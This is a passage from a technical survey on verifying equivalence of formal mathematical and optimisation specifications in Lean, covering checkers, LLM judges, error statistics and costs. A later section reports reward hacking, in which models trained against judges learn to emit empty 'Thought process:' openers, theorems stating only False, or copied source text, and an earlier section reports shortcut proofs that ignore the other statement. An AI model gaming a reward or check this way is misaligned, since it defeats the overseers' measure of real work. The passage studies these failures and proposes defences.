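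Textbooks consist largely of theorems, and any two theorems are provably equivalent, so a checker with a strong enough prover would accept almost any true statement as a translation of any other. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which are provably equivalent now that both have Lean proofs. A weak prover would reject this pair, but only because it couldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

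A similar loophole is why Robbins and colleagues apply FLARE's definition only to hard optimisation problems.

### Restricting the search

BEq and BEq+, two tests from 2025, are designed to exclude empty proofs by limiting how the prover works. To check one direction, BEq writes the first statement as a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, so that later proofs can use it. It then looks for a proof of the second statement that mentions the first. It starts with `exact?`, which searches for a single fact that finishes the proof, and then tries a language model limited to eleven tactics. BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, so it gives the same verdict every time and runs on an ordinary processor.

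Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, trained a translation model with the strictest form of BEq, which uses only `exact?`, as the reward. This reward gives no credit for a correct translation if proving its equivalence takes more than one short step.

BEq+ restricts the search and requires the proof to name the other statement, but a proof can meet both requirements without relying on that statement. Li and colleagues describe a case in which BEq+ accepted a pair of statements from a textbook exercise on closed sets. The reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets lie inside two disjoint open sets. The candidate is that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition.

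To derive the reference from the candidate, the written proof names the candidate in a step that shows the sets are disjoint. Lean uses a hypothesis for that step instead, and a library theorem completes the proof. The candidate therefore doesn't appear in the proof term, the complete internal proof that Lean's kernel checks. In the other direction, the reference does appear, but the proof can apply it only after showing that the sets are disjoint, which was already the goal.

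Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated theorems that Lean can prove equivalent, and BEq+ accepted 94 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the prover. It did far better on ordinary translation errors. ProofNetVerif contains Lean translations of undergraduate mathematics that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. BEq+ accepted two of the 2,236 unfaithful translations with its own strategies, and 16 when GPT-5.6 Luna helped with the search. Using Luna also raised recall from 60.7 to 68.9 per cent on 787 pairs that the researchers had confirmed as equivalent, so it added about 65 correct acceptances and 14 false ones.

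### Steps that rephrase without proving

SemantEq, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, fixes the permitted steps before any prover runs. Two statements are equivalent under its definition if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds:

1. Logical rearrangement changes the order or grouping of the claims in a statement. "x is even and x > 2" can become "x > 2 and x is even", but the step may not add or remove a basic claim.
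2. Rewriting replaces one expression with another that the library states to be equal or equivalent. Mathlib states that two sets are disjoint exactly when their intersection is empty, so either phrase can replace the other.
3. A change of variables adds a variable or fills one in. A claim about every x, for example, gives a claim about y + 1.
4. Structural weakening drops part of a claim or adds a condition, as when "A and B" becomes "A".

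The first two kinds of step are reversible. The other two can lose content, so the definition requires a separate chain back.

One example concerns the average of 90 numbers, which come from a trigonometric identity in an olympiad problem. One statement divides the total by 90, and the other divides each number by 90 before adding. Two library equations turn the first statement into the second, which shows that the two are equivalent but doesn't prove the identity.

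Li and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the definition. Some library equations hold only under a condition. If a chain may use any library theorem to meet that condition, it can connect two statements that have nothing else in common. Their search program therefore limits which facts may meet a condition and applies four audits to exclude proofs that ignore the other statement. They tested what each audit contributes by removing it and running the program on 100 non-equivalent pairs.

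| Audit | What it rejects | False equivalences without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | a goal with an extra part that the program can prove on its own | 19 |
| Proof-term grading | a proof term that uses library facts of the wrong kind | 8 |
| Explosion check | a proof that derives a contradiction and concludes the goal from it | 3 |
| Replay | a step that still works after the program removes the other statement | 2 |
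| All four removed | | 35 |

With all four audits in place, the program accepted none of the 100 pairs, while BEq+ accepted 54. The choice of pairs disadvantages BEq+, because Li and colleagues included all ten of its known false equivalences from ProofNetVerif and built another 50 pairs to exploit such weaknesses.

The main test used 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, after Li and colleagues had corrected some of the labels.

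| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 369) | Non-equivalent pairs accepted (of 934) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemantEq search | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The search can wrongly judge two specifications equivalent. Li and colleagues know of one such case among pairs outside this test. The candidate required an ordering that its conclusion never used, and the program supplied one of its own.

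The search also misses a third of the equivalent pairs. On a slightly larger set of 407 equivalent pairs, nearly nine times as much processor time added only three acceptances. Proving many of the missed pairs equivalent requires a new object or an intermediate lemma, and the program can't create either.

### Auditing proofs that a model has written

A language model can supply those missing pieces, but it can also take the shortcuts that the search was built to avoid. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for proofs in both directions on 511 pairs. They had classified 407 of the pairs as equivalent and 104 as not equivalent. They used four prompts. In one they asked for the shortest proof that Lean would accept, in another they set no limits on technique, and in the other two they asked the model to derive the goal from the other statement.

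Lean accepted proofs in both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under the first prompt and 45 under the second. Relying only on Lean's verdict would have meant classifying all of these pairs as equivalent. In one proof, the model named a fact it had extracted from the other statement, never used it, and finished with a library theorem.

A second program then audited each proof term, working down from the goal. It accepts a library fact where the fact justifies rewriting one expression as another, but not where it proves part of the goal outright. The other statement must contribute to every part of the proof, including each branch of a case split. The program also checks what the proof substitutes into that statement, because a general theorem can yield an unrelated result when applied to objects that do not appear in the goal.

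The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt, but only 16 of them could have produced a false equivalence. Li and colleagues had reviewed the labels of the other 88 partly because the audit had failed to certify those pairs in both directions. The search has a stronger record, because 832 of its 934 correct rejections agree with the labels that ProofNetVerif's creators published.

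With the best prompt, the audit certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, or 81.1 per cent, compared with 266 for the search alone. Together, the two methods certified 341. For 20 of the 77 pairs that the audit missed, the model had no working proof in at least one direction. For the other 57, or 14 per cent of the equivalent pairs, Lean accepted the proofs but the stricter audit rejected at least one. Another proof of the same pair might have passed, but the model had only one session per pair and did not receive the audit's verdict.

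A strict relation can also reject pairs that many readers would accept. A 1983 olympiad problem is to find all functions from the positive numbers to the positive numbers that meet certain conditions, and the answer is f(x) = 1/x. The reference builds positivity into the function's type. The candidate uses functions on all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions, so it also includes the obvious claim that 1/x is positive for every positive x.

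A language model judged the two statements equivalent, and a handwritten Lean proof confirmed that each implies the other. But the audit rejected the pair, and Li and colleagues changed its label to "not equivalent" because the candidate includes a claim that the reference doesn't. When they moved positivity into a hypothesis, the audit certified both directions. Someone who only wants to know whether the candidate states the olympiad problem correctly could reasonably accept both versions.

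### Matching assumptions with assumptions

Yu and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, require the parts of the two statements to match. Their checker, ACE, pairs up the variables, then compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusion with conclusion. If the statements have no assumptions, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality. Lean must confirm every comparison under the same pairing of variables.

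Under this definition, "if x > 0 then x + y > 0" is equivalent to "if b > 0 then a + b > 0", with x matched to b and y to a. But "if P then Q" is not generally equivalent to "if not Q then not P", even though they are logically equivalent. Similarly, a < b is not equivalent to a + 1 < b + 1, because a and a + 1 are different numbers.

ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs that BEq+ had wrongly accepted, and none of 50 pairs with a small change in meaning, such as an extra requirement that a group be commutative. LeanScorer, a language-model judge that reads the textbook sentence and the candidate, accepted 42 per cent of the pairs with a small change.

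The old problem can still occur within a part of a statement. For example, "if n > 0 then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0 then n × 1 = n" have identical assumptions. Both conclusions hold for every n, so Lean can prove them equivalent, and the definition accepts the pair. Most theorems' conclusions don't hold without their assumptions, which limits the problem. Yu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would also compare the structure within each part, but it would reject more rewordings.

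ACE already rejects many. With GPT-5.6 Luna as its prover, it gave these verdicts on the 787 pairs that the researchers had confirmed as equivalent:

| Verdict | Share of equivalent pairs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 58.6% |
| Not equivalent | 31.9% |
| Inconclusive | 9.5% |

In one pair that ACE rejected, the reference assumes that every set in a sequence is "open and dense", while the candidate splits this into two assumptions. In another, the candidate replaces a standard term with its definition. The "not equivalent" verdict is correct under ACE's definition of equivalence, but a user who takes it as evidence of a translation error could discard a good translation.

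Yu et al. and Li et al. used different pairs and corrected the labels differently, so their recall figures aren't directly comparable. Both teams ran BEq+ with its own strategies, and its recall was about 61 per cent each time. ACE's recall was slightly lower than that, and the SemantEq search's was slightly higher. SemantEq also permits some changes that ACE doesn't, such as replacing "every natural number" with "every integer that is at least 0".

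### A sound proof about the wrong model

In the examples so far, both statements were already in Lean, but in FLARE the language model writes the Lean versions itself. Suppose a rewrite of the workshop model omits the original's limit of 70 bookshelves, and the language model, having just translated the original, mistakenly copies the limit into the Lean version of the rewrite. Lean would accept a proof that these two identical Lean versions are equivalent, even though the rewrite that the workshop actually uses allows 100 bookshelves. The proof would contain no `sorry` and no extra axioms, so it would pass FLARE's final check.

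Robbins and colleagues ran two audits for such errors and found none. In the first, a doctoral student in operations research read all 109 Lean formulations in their test collection line by line. Nine were handwritten, and Claude Code had produced the rest using those nine as examples. In the second, a language model judged every Lean translation from the main FLARE experiment, and people reviewed a selection to check the model's judgments.

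That is good evidence but not conclusive. If 2.7 per cent of such translations were wrong, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in 109. The student also read the versions in the collection, whereas FLARE writes new ones each time it runs. For most of those, the evidence that the certificate concerns the right model is itself a direct judge's verdict.

Lean catches only some translation errors. FLARE's Lean definition of a formulation doesn't require the constraints to be linear or the variables to be real numbers, so a mistranslation that made a constraint nonlinear might not cause an error message. Gadgil and colleagues' false refutations of equivalent SQL queries had a similar cause.

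Robbins and colleagues propose replacing the language model with an ordinary program for this step. Many users already write their models in an exact format, such as the modelling language AMPL or the data structure MathOptInterface. A program could translate these into Lean the same way every time, and the language model would write only the proof. A bug in that program could affect many certificates, but people could test the program once and fix the bug for everyone.

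Robbins and colleagues leave this program to future work, so nobody has measured how many formulations it would cover. It would lower recall when a formulation uses a feature the program can't translate or exists only as a description in words. The assumptions about the data and the rule for converting one formulation's data into the other's would also have to be stated exactly.

Until such a program exists, a user can compare the two Lean formulations and the parameter map with the original models. The user doesn't need to read the proof, which is usually the longest part, because Lean checks it. The comparison takes time but doesn't reduce recall, as long as the user corrects any mistakes and reruns the proof.

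### A mistake in the reference

Even a perfect comparison shows only that the candidate agrees with the reference. If the reference is wrong, a candidate that has the same mistake passes and a correct one may fail.

*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports several such references. Its system, also called Sage, translates competition problems into Lean and revises each attempt using Lean's error messages and a language model's criticism. The researchers compared 91 of its translations of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, all approved by a language-model judge, with human-written versions in Compfiles, a public collection. For each pair, a language model tried to prove the two statements equivalent, Lean checked the proof, and another language model looked for proofs that derived one statement without using the other.

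| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Lean certified the two versions as equivalent | 70 |
| Unresolved | 11 |
| Defect or unfinished part in the human reference | 8 |
| Proof that established each version separately | 1 |
| Error in Sage's version alone | 1 |

The last error came from subtracting natural numbers. Lean returns 0 when the result would be negative, so 2 − 5 is 0, and Sage's version did not account for this. In the unresolved cases, the two versions often represented the same thing differently. For example, one described points in the plane as pairs of coordinates, while the other used Mathlib's general definition of Euclidean space.

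The eight reference defects vary in seriousness:

- One problem asks for two separate groups, chosen from ten two-digit numbers, that have the same total. The reference allows both groups to be empty, which makes the problem trivial.
- Two references are false. One leaves out the last term of a sum, and the other fails when a set of prime numbers is empty.
- Two contain `sorry` inside the statement itself, so part of the statement is missing.
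- One adds a condition that the contest does not impose.
- One replaces the condition that a function never exceeds 1 in size with the condition that it has some upper limit. The result is still true and covers more functions than the contest does.
- In the last, the English description says that each girl and boy solved at most one problem in common, while the Lean version says at least one. The 2001 contest says at least one, so the Lean version was right. Sage had translated the faulty English correctly.

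Of the 21 pairs without an accepted certificate, only one failed because of an error in Sage's version alone. A developer who treated every failure as a bad translation would have discarded several good ones. Hirtz and colleagues judged Sage's version more faithful than the reference in four of the eight cases. This comparison cannot detect mistakes that both versions share, so the 70 certified pairs could still contain some.

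It therefore makes sense to test a reference before relying on it. A prover can try to refute it, and Hirtz and colleagues refuted the two false ones this way. A prover can also look for a suspiciously short proof, which would catch the problem with the empty groups. These tests don't lower recall, because they reject no candidates. They are unlikely to catch an unwanted extra condition, because the statement can still be true and hard to prove.

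Another option is to compare the candidate with several statements instead of one. In Li and colleagues' ShadowBench, a language model drafts several related statements for each problem and experts review them. A candidate gets full credit only if it implies every statement and the statements together imply it. The result then doesn't depend on a single reference, but every new problem needs its own statements and expert review.

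A direct judge can avoid the reference by comparing the candidate with the original text. Hirtz and colleagues tested Sage's language-model judge on all 3,752 pairs in ProofNetVerif. Under the published labels, it had a recall of 80.9 per cent and a precision of 82.1 per cent, so nearly one in five of the translations it accepted were labelled "unfaithful". The SemantEq search, tested under the same labels but on only 1,303 of the pairs, had perfect precision and a lower recall of 51.4 per cent.

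A developer can require both a certificate that the candidate agrees with the reference and a judgment that the candidate matches the original text. The judgment may catch a mistake that the candidate and the reference share, but requiring both can't give higher recall than requiring the certificate alone.

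## Measuring a judge and choosing between a verdict and a certificate

The error rates reported so far come from other people's pairs, and they vary widely with the model, the prompt and the kind of rewrite. Someone using a direct judge on hundreds of pairs needs to know how often it errs on their own pairs.

### A test on one's own pairs

The test needs pairs with known answers and separate scores for recall and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of non-equivalent pairs that the judge calls equivalent.

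Equivalent pairs can come from rewrites already proved correct. The non-equivalent pairs should include hard negatives, which look equivalent but aren't. A good way to make one is to take a thorough, correct rewrite and change one number, such as the demand limit in the morning and afternoon model of the workshop. Some changes leave the specifications equivalent, so a pair should go into the test only after a counterexample has confirmed the difference.

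How often a judge wrongly accepts non-equivalent pairs can depend heavily on which pairs are tested. BEq+, the proof-based test for Lean statements, accepted 10 of 934 non-equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, or about 1 per cent. Li and colleagues also built 50 harder pairs, for example by adding an extra claim to a statement or by pairing it with a neighbouring theorem about the same objects. BEq+ accepted 44 of those, or 88 per cent. These rates are so different that averaging them would be meaningless. Hard pairs are useful for finding what can fool a judge, but estimating how often that happens requires a random sample of real pairs.

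Each pair should go to the judge several times, in both orders. If the relation is one-directional, as with compiler rewrites, the order in the prompt can change, but the direction being tested must stay the same.

Agreement between runs does not always make a verdict more reliable. Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, asked a Qwen3.5 model ten times how well statements in Lean's library matched statements in an online textbook of algebraic geometry. "Exact match" was right 68 per cent of the time when the model gave that answer at least twice, and 93 per cent when it did so all ten times. "No match" improved in the same way, from 72 to 97 per cent. "Equivalent" did not improve: it was right for 58 per cent of the 86 statements that received it at least twice, and for 56 per cent of the 16 that received it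 at least eight times. With a second way of selecting candidates, the figure for "equivalent" rose from 69 to 78 per cent, but the higher figure is based on nine statements.

### How many pairs are enough

Robbins and colleagues report that their direct judge with Claude Opus 5 gave 36 correct rejections and no false equivalences, with three verdicts on each of 12 pairs. If a judge wrongly accepts a share r of non-equivalent pairs, its chance of getting 12 different ones right is (1 − r)¹², which is 5 per cent when r is 22 per cent. A perfect score on 12 pairs is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false-equivalence rate of up to 22 per cent.

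| Different non-equivalent pairs, no errors | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Using the second row for the 36 verdicts would be wrong, because a model that misreads a constraint once will probably misread it again. Extra runs show whether the model is consistent but add no new pairs. Even 12 may overstate the number of independent pairs, because three concern the travelling-salesman problem, and a judge could easily get all three right or all three wrong.

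The table is also valid only if nobody adjusted the prompt on the same pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned it on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of them. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9 per cent. That implies it agreed on about 16 of the 39 projects not used for tuning, or 41 per cent.

### One judge, two batches

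Suppose a judge has a recall of 95 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 3 per cent, and someone runs it on two batches of 1,000 pairs.

| | 100 equivalent pairs | 900 equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 95 | 855 |
| False equivalences | 27 | 3 |
| Precision | 78% | 99.7% |
| Missed equivalences | 5 | 45 |
| Correct rejections | 873 | 97 |
| Rejections that are wrong | 0.6% | 32% |

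In the first batch, more than one acceptance in five is wrong because so many of the pairs are non-equivalent. In the second, nearly all the acceptances are right, but a third of the rejections are wrong. An automatic search that proposes many doubtful rewrites will produce something like the first batch, and a careful engineer will produce something like the second. A precision figure measured on one batch doesn't apply to the other.

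The share of pairs that the judge accepts is also a biased estimate of the share that are equivalent. Here it is 12.2 per cent when the truth is 10, and 85.8 per cent when the truth is 90. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978 and was meant for imperfect screening tests:

```
true share = (accepted share − false acceptance rate)
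             / (recall − false acceptance rate)
```

For the first batch, this gives (0.122 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.10, as it should. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which of the 122 pairs were wrongly accepted.

In practice the two rates are estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a recall of 90 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 30 per cent, and accepts 30 per cent of a very large batch. A confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 labelled examples. To correct the batch's acceptance rate, the labelled pairs have to resemble the batch. A false acceptance rate measured on hard negatives alone would be too high, and the correction would be too large.

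### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a test's labels also count against the judge. When Li and colleagues reviewed the ProofNetVerif labels in their test, they changed 102 of the 471 "equivalent" labels to "not equivalent". They didn't review the pairs labelled "not equivalent", so no labels changed in the other direction. A person made every final decision, but in 88 cases the review began because their own programs had failed to certify the pair.

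Their search accepted the same 242 equivalent pairs under both sets of labels, but its recall rose from 51.4 to 65.6 per cent because there were now 369 pairs to find instead of 471. The recall of BEq+ also rose, from 48.8 to 61.8 per cent, so the ranking didn't change. A judge that agreed perfectly with the new labels would have had a recall of only 78 per cent under the old ones.

ProofNetVerif records whether a translation is faithful to the textbook. Some of the changes arise because Li and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether it makes the same claim as the reference. For example, four translations of one exercise assume that any two elements can be compared. This fits the textbook, but the reference covers a more general kind of ordering, so both labels are defensible.

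Labelling mistakes among the non-equivalent pairs distort the false acceptance rate. If five of 100 pairs labelled non-equivalent are really equivalent, a perfect judge will appear to have a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent. Gießing and colleagues looked at 16 of a model's "exact match" verdicts that were marked wrong in their answer key, and found that 14 were correct matches the annotators had not recorded.

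So it's useful to reread the cases where the judge and the answer key disagree. But if reviewers check only those labels, every correction raises the judge's score. A fair review also includes a random sample of cases where the judge and the key agree, and reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict.

### Putting machine-checked evidence in the prompt

One compromise is to keep the judge but show it evidence from a verifier. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on a related task, judging whether a Lean statement matches its informal source. Its tool looks for a counterexample to the statement, tests whether the hypotheses contradict each other, and drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem needs it. On about 1,500 statements, a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy was 0.845 without this evidence and 0.840 with it in the prompt.

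The tool doesn't always find evidence, but the evidence it finds is good. It found a counterexample or a contradiction for 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled "unfaithful". But the judge had already flagged 40 of the 47, so when Che and colleagues let these findings overrule the judge, only seven verdicts changed. Five changed for the better, and accuracy rose to 0.847. The other two statements were labeled faithful, but they are false for n = 0, so their labels are questionable. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but don't express what was intended, which no test of the Lean statement alone can detect.

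Extra evidence changes little if it covers few cases or mostly repeats what the judge has already detected. It should help more when both specifications are formal, because a confirmed counterexample then proves they are not equivalent. The program that checked the counterexample can record "not equivalent" itself, so such cases don't need the judge.

### What a mistake costs

On average, FLARE's proofs cost $1.18 per pair and FLARE-NL's verdicts cost $0.048. Whether a proof is worth the extra money depends on what happens when a judge wrongly calls two specifications equivalent.

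A proof attempt costs $1.18. If it would expose any mistake, it is worth making on a pair the judge has accepted when $1.18 is less than the chance that the verdict is wrong times the cost of acting on a wrong verdict. In the batch with 100 equivalent pairs, 27 of 122 acceptances are wrong, so an attempt is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $5.33. In the batch with 900, only 3 of 858 are wrong, and the threshold is about $337. A mistake would cost less than either threshold for a student comparing homework solutions, and far more than both for a company that will run its power stations on the new model.

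The number of pairs also matters, since a person can check three by hand but not 3,000. Sometimes no verifier is usable, because the programs depend on a network or the model uses a feature the solver doesn't support.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | direct judge, with spot checks |
| Mistakes are expensive and a verifier exists | a certificate for every pair that goes into use |
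| Mistakes are expensive and no verifier exists | direct judge and tests, then an expert |
| Many pairs, most of them probably wrong | direct judge first, certificates for what it accepts |
| A check exists that is fast and rarely accepts wrongly | that check first, direct judge for the rest |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the arrangement in the last row on the small equivalence task of deciding whether a model's answer to a maths problem equals the reference answer. Programs with handwritten rules were right more than 99 per cent of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Passing the rejected answers to a language model raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98 per cent.

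### Reading first, proving second

Robbins and colleagues suggest the opposite order for optimisation models, where the proof is the expensive step. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the direct judge accepts 300:

| Plan | Reading | Proving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove everything | – | 1,000 × $1.18 | $1,180 |
| Read, then prove what the judge accepts | 1,000 × $0.048 = $48 | 300 × $1.18 = $354 | $402 |

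The plan saves two thirds of the money and, if the proofs run one after another, cuts the proving time from 114 hours to 34. Having the judge read the pairs saves more than it costs whenever the judge rejects more than about 4 per cent of them, but the saving shrinks as the share of good rewrites grows. If the judge accepted 858 pairs, the total would be $1,060.

Harder proofs would cost more. At $2.65 each, the average for the practical problems in FLARE's test, the 300 proofs would come to $795.

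The plan lowers recall because an equivalent pair that the judge rejects never reaches the prover, so the two steps' misses add up. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 40 of 42 equivalent pairs as a judge and proved 41 of 42. If its misses in the two roles were independent, about 93 per cent of equivalent pairs would get through both steps. The plan also produces no evidence for the 700 rejected pairs.

A false verdict of equivalence in the first step, however, leads only to a failed proof attempt. A judge used this way should therefore lean towards accepting pairs. Someone screening pairs with FLARE-NL could reverse its instruction to answer "no" when in doubt, or allow "inconclusive" and send those pairs to the prover too. Nobody has published a test of either change.

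Sending a random 50 of the 700 rejected pairs to the prover would cost about $59 and give an estimate of the loss. If the prover proved two of them equivalent, the best estimate would be 28 missed equivalences, but with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 96. The estimate would be too low if the prover missed some equivalent pairs.

### Judges as training rewards

Using a judge to train a model is much riskier than using it to sort a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more common. If the judge wrongly accepts a kind of answer that the model sometimes produces, the model learns to produce it more often, so an error that was rare when the judge was tested can become the usual case during training.

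Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge of maths answers, which raised its recall on the answers that the rules had rejected from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. When they used it as a reward, the best model trained with it averaged 55.6 per cent on maths tests, compared with 57.3 per cent for one trained with the original judge, because the model had learned to write text that the fine-tuned judge mistook for a correct answer. Larger judges can be fooled too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained with a 72-billion-parameter judge ended up writing openers such as "Thought process:" with no solution after them.

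In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict the first loophole a model will exploit during training by multiplying how often the model writes a given string by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a string that the model writes 1 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about 1.5 rewards a step. A string that the model writes 0.1 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns only about 0.2. The model began to exploit a loophole in 12 of the main runs, and the first string it exploited was always the one with the highest product. In only six of those runs was that string also the one the judge accepted most often. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to these failures.

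The model exploited loopholes only on hard problems, where a false reward is often the only reward in its group and so has more influence. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning string in two runs, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Their evidence comes from one small model, which almost never wrote these strings by itself, so they had to plant them in its earlier training.

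Some errors in the reward do little harm to training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with errors added to the reward. The best average score was 0.892 with 5 per cent errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30 per cent. Random errors give a model no pattern to learn, whereas a real judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of input.

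The closest example to equivalence checking is *FormaRL* (2025), which trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean. The model is rewarded only if its statement compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the source. When the reward used only the compiler check, the model wrote theorems that state only `False`, which compile. It copied the English text into its answer when the reward used only the consistency check. A manual review of the model trained with both checks found no sign that it was exploiting the judge.

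A certificate can also be a bad reward if the claim is too loose. A prover asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can answer "the set of x with x² = 4", and Lean accepts the proof even though the prover hasn't solved the equation. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by letting their prover propose new answers only when they are plain numbers.

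They also use proofs to find bad translations. One problem is to find how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets four. A faulty Lean version required only that the answer divide 12, so the prover could prove both 3 and 6. When a question has only one answer, proving two different answers shows that the formal statement is wrong, without any judge. This test found errors in at least 6.1 per cent of the statements from translation models of various sizes.

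Anyone who trains a model on equivalence verdicts can use these precautions. Before training, they can sample the model's output and look for degenerate candidates that the judge accepts, such as a trivial statement or a near-copy of the source. During training, they can run a second check on a sample of outputs and leave its results out of the reward. If the reward rises but the pass rate on the second check doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

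### Reporting the results

A report should keep verdicts with evidence apart from those without. Suppose the two-stage plan ends like this:

| Result | Basis | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | the verifier accepted a proof | 280 |
| Refuted | a program confirmed a counterexample | 610 |
| Inconclusive, judge says "equivalent" | no proof found | 20 |
| Inconclusive, judge says "not equivalent" | no counterexample found | 90 |

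If the verifier checked the right claims, between 280 and 390 of the 1,000 pairs are equivalent, whatever the judge's error rates. Adding the last two rows to "equivalent" and "not equivalent" would give a single figure of 300, which looks more precise but depends partly on unchecked verdicts. If a later step needs a yes or a no, the report should state how it treats the 110 inconclusive pairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both of a judge's error rates with confidence intervals, the number of labelled examples used to estimate them, and the sources of randomness that the intervals cover. It also warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's output hold for another's. For equivalence judgments, readers also need to know the exact relation being judged, the number of distinct pairs as well as the number of runs, and the source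 of the labels.

The record should identify the exact versions of both specifications, including any definitions they rely on. Che and colleagues followed 12,898 simulated review decisions through 229 changes to Lean's mathematics library. The changes made 118 decisions out of date, including 78 where the theorem's text had not changed.
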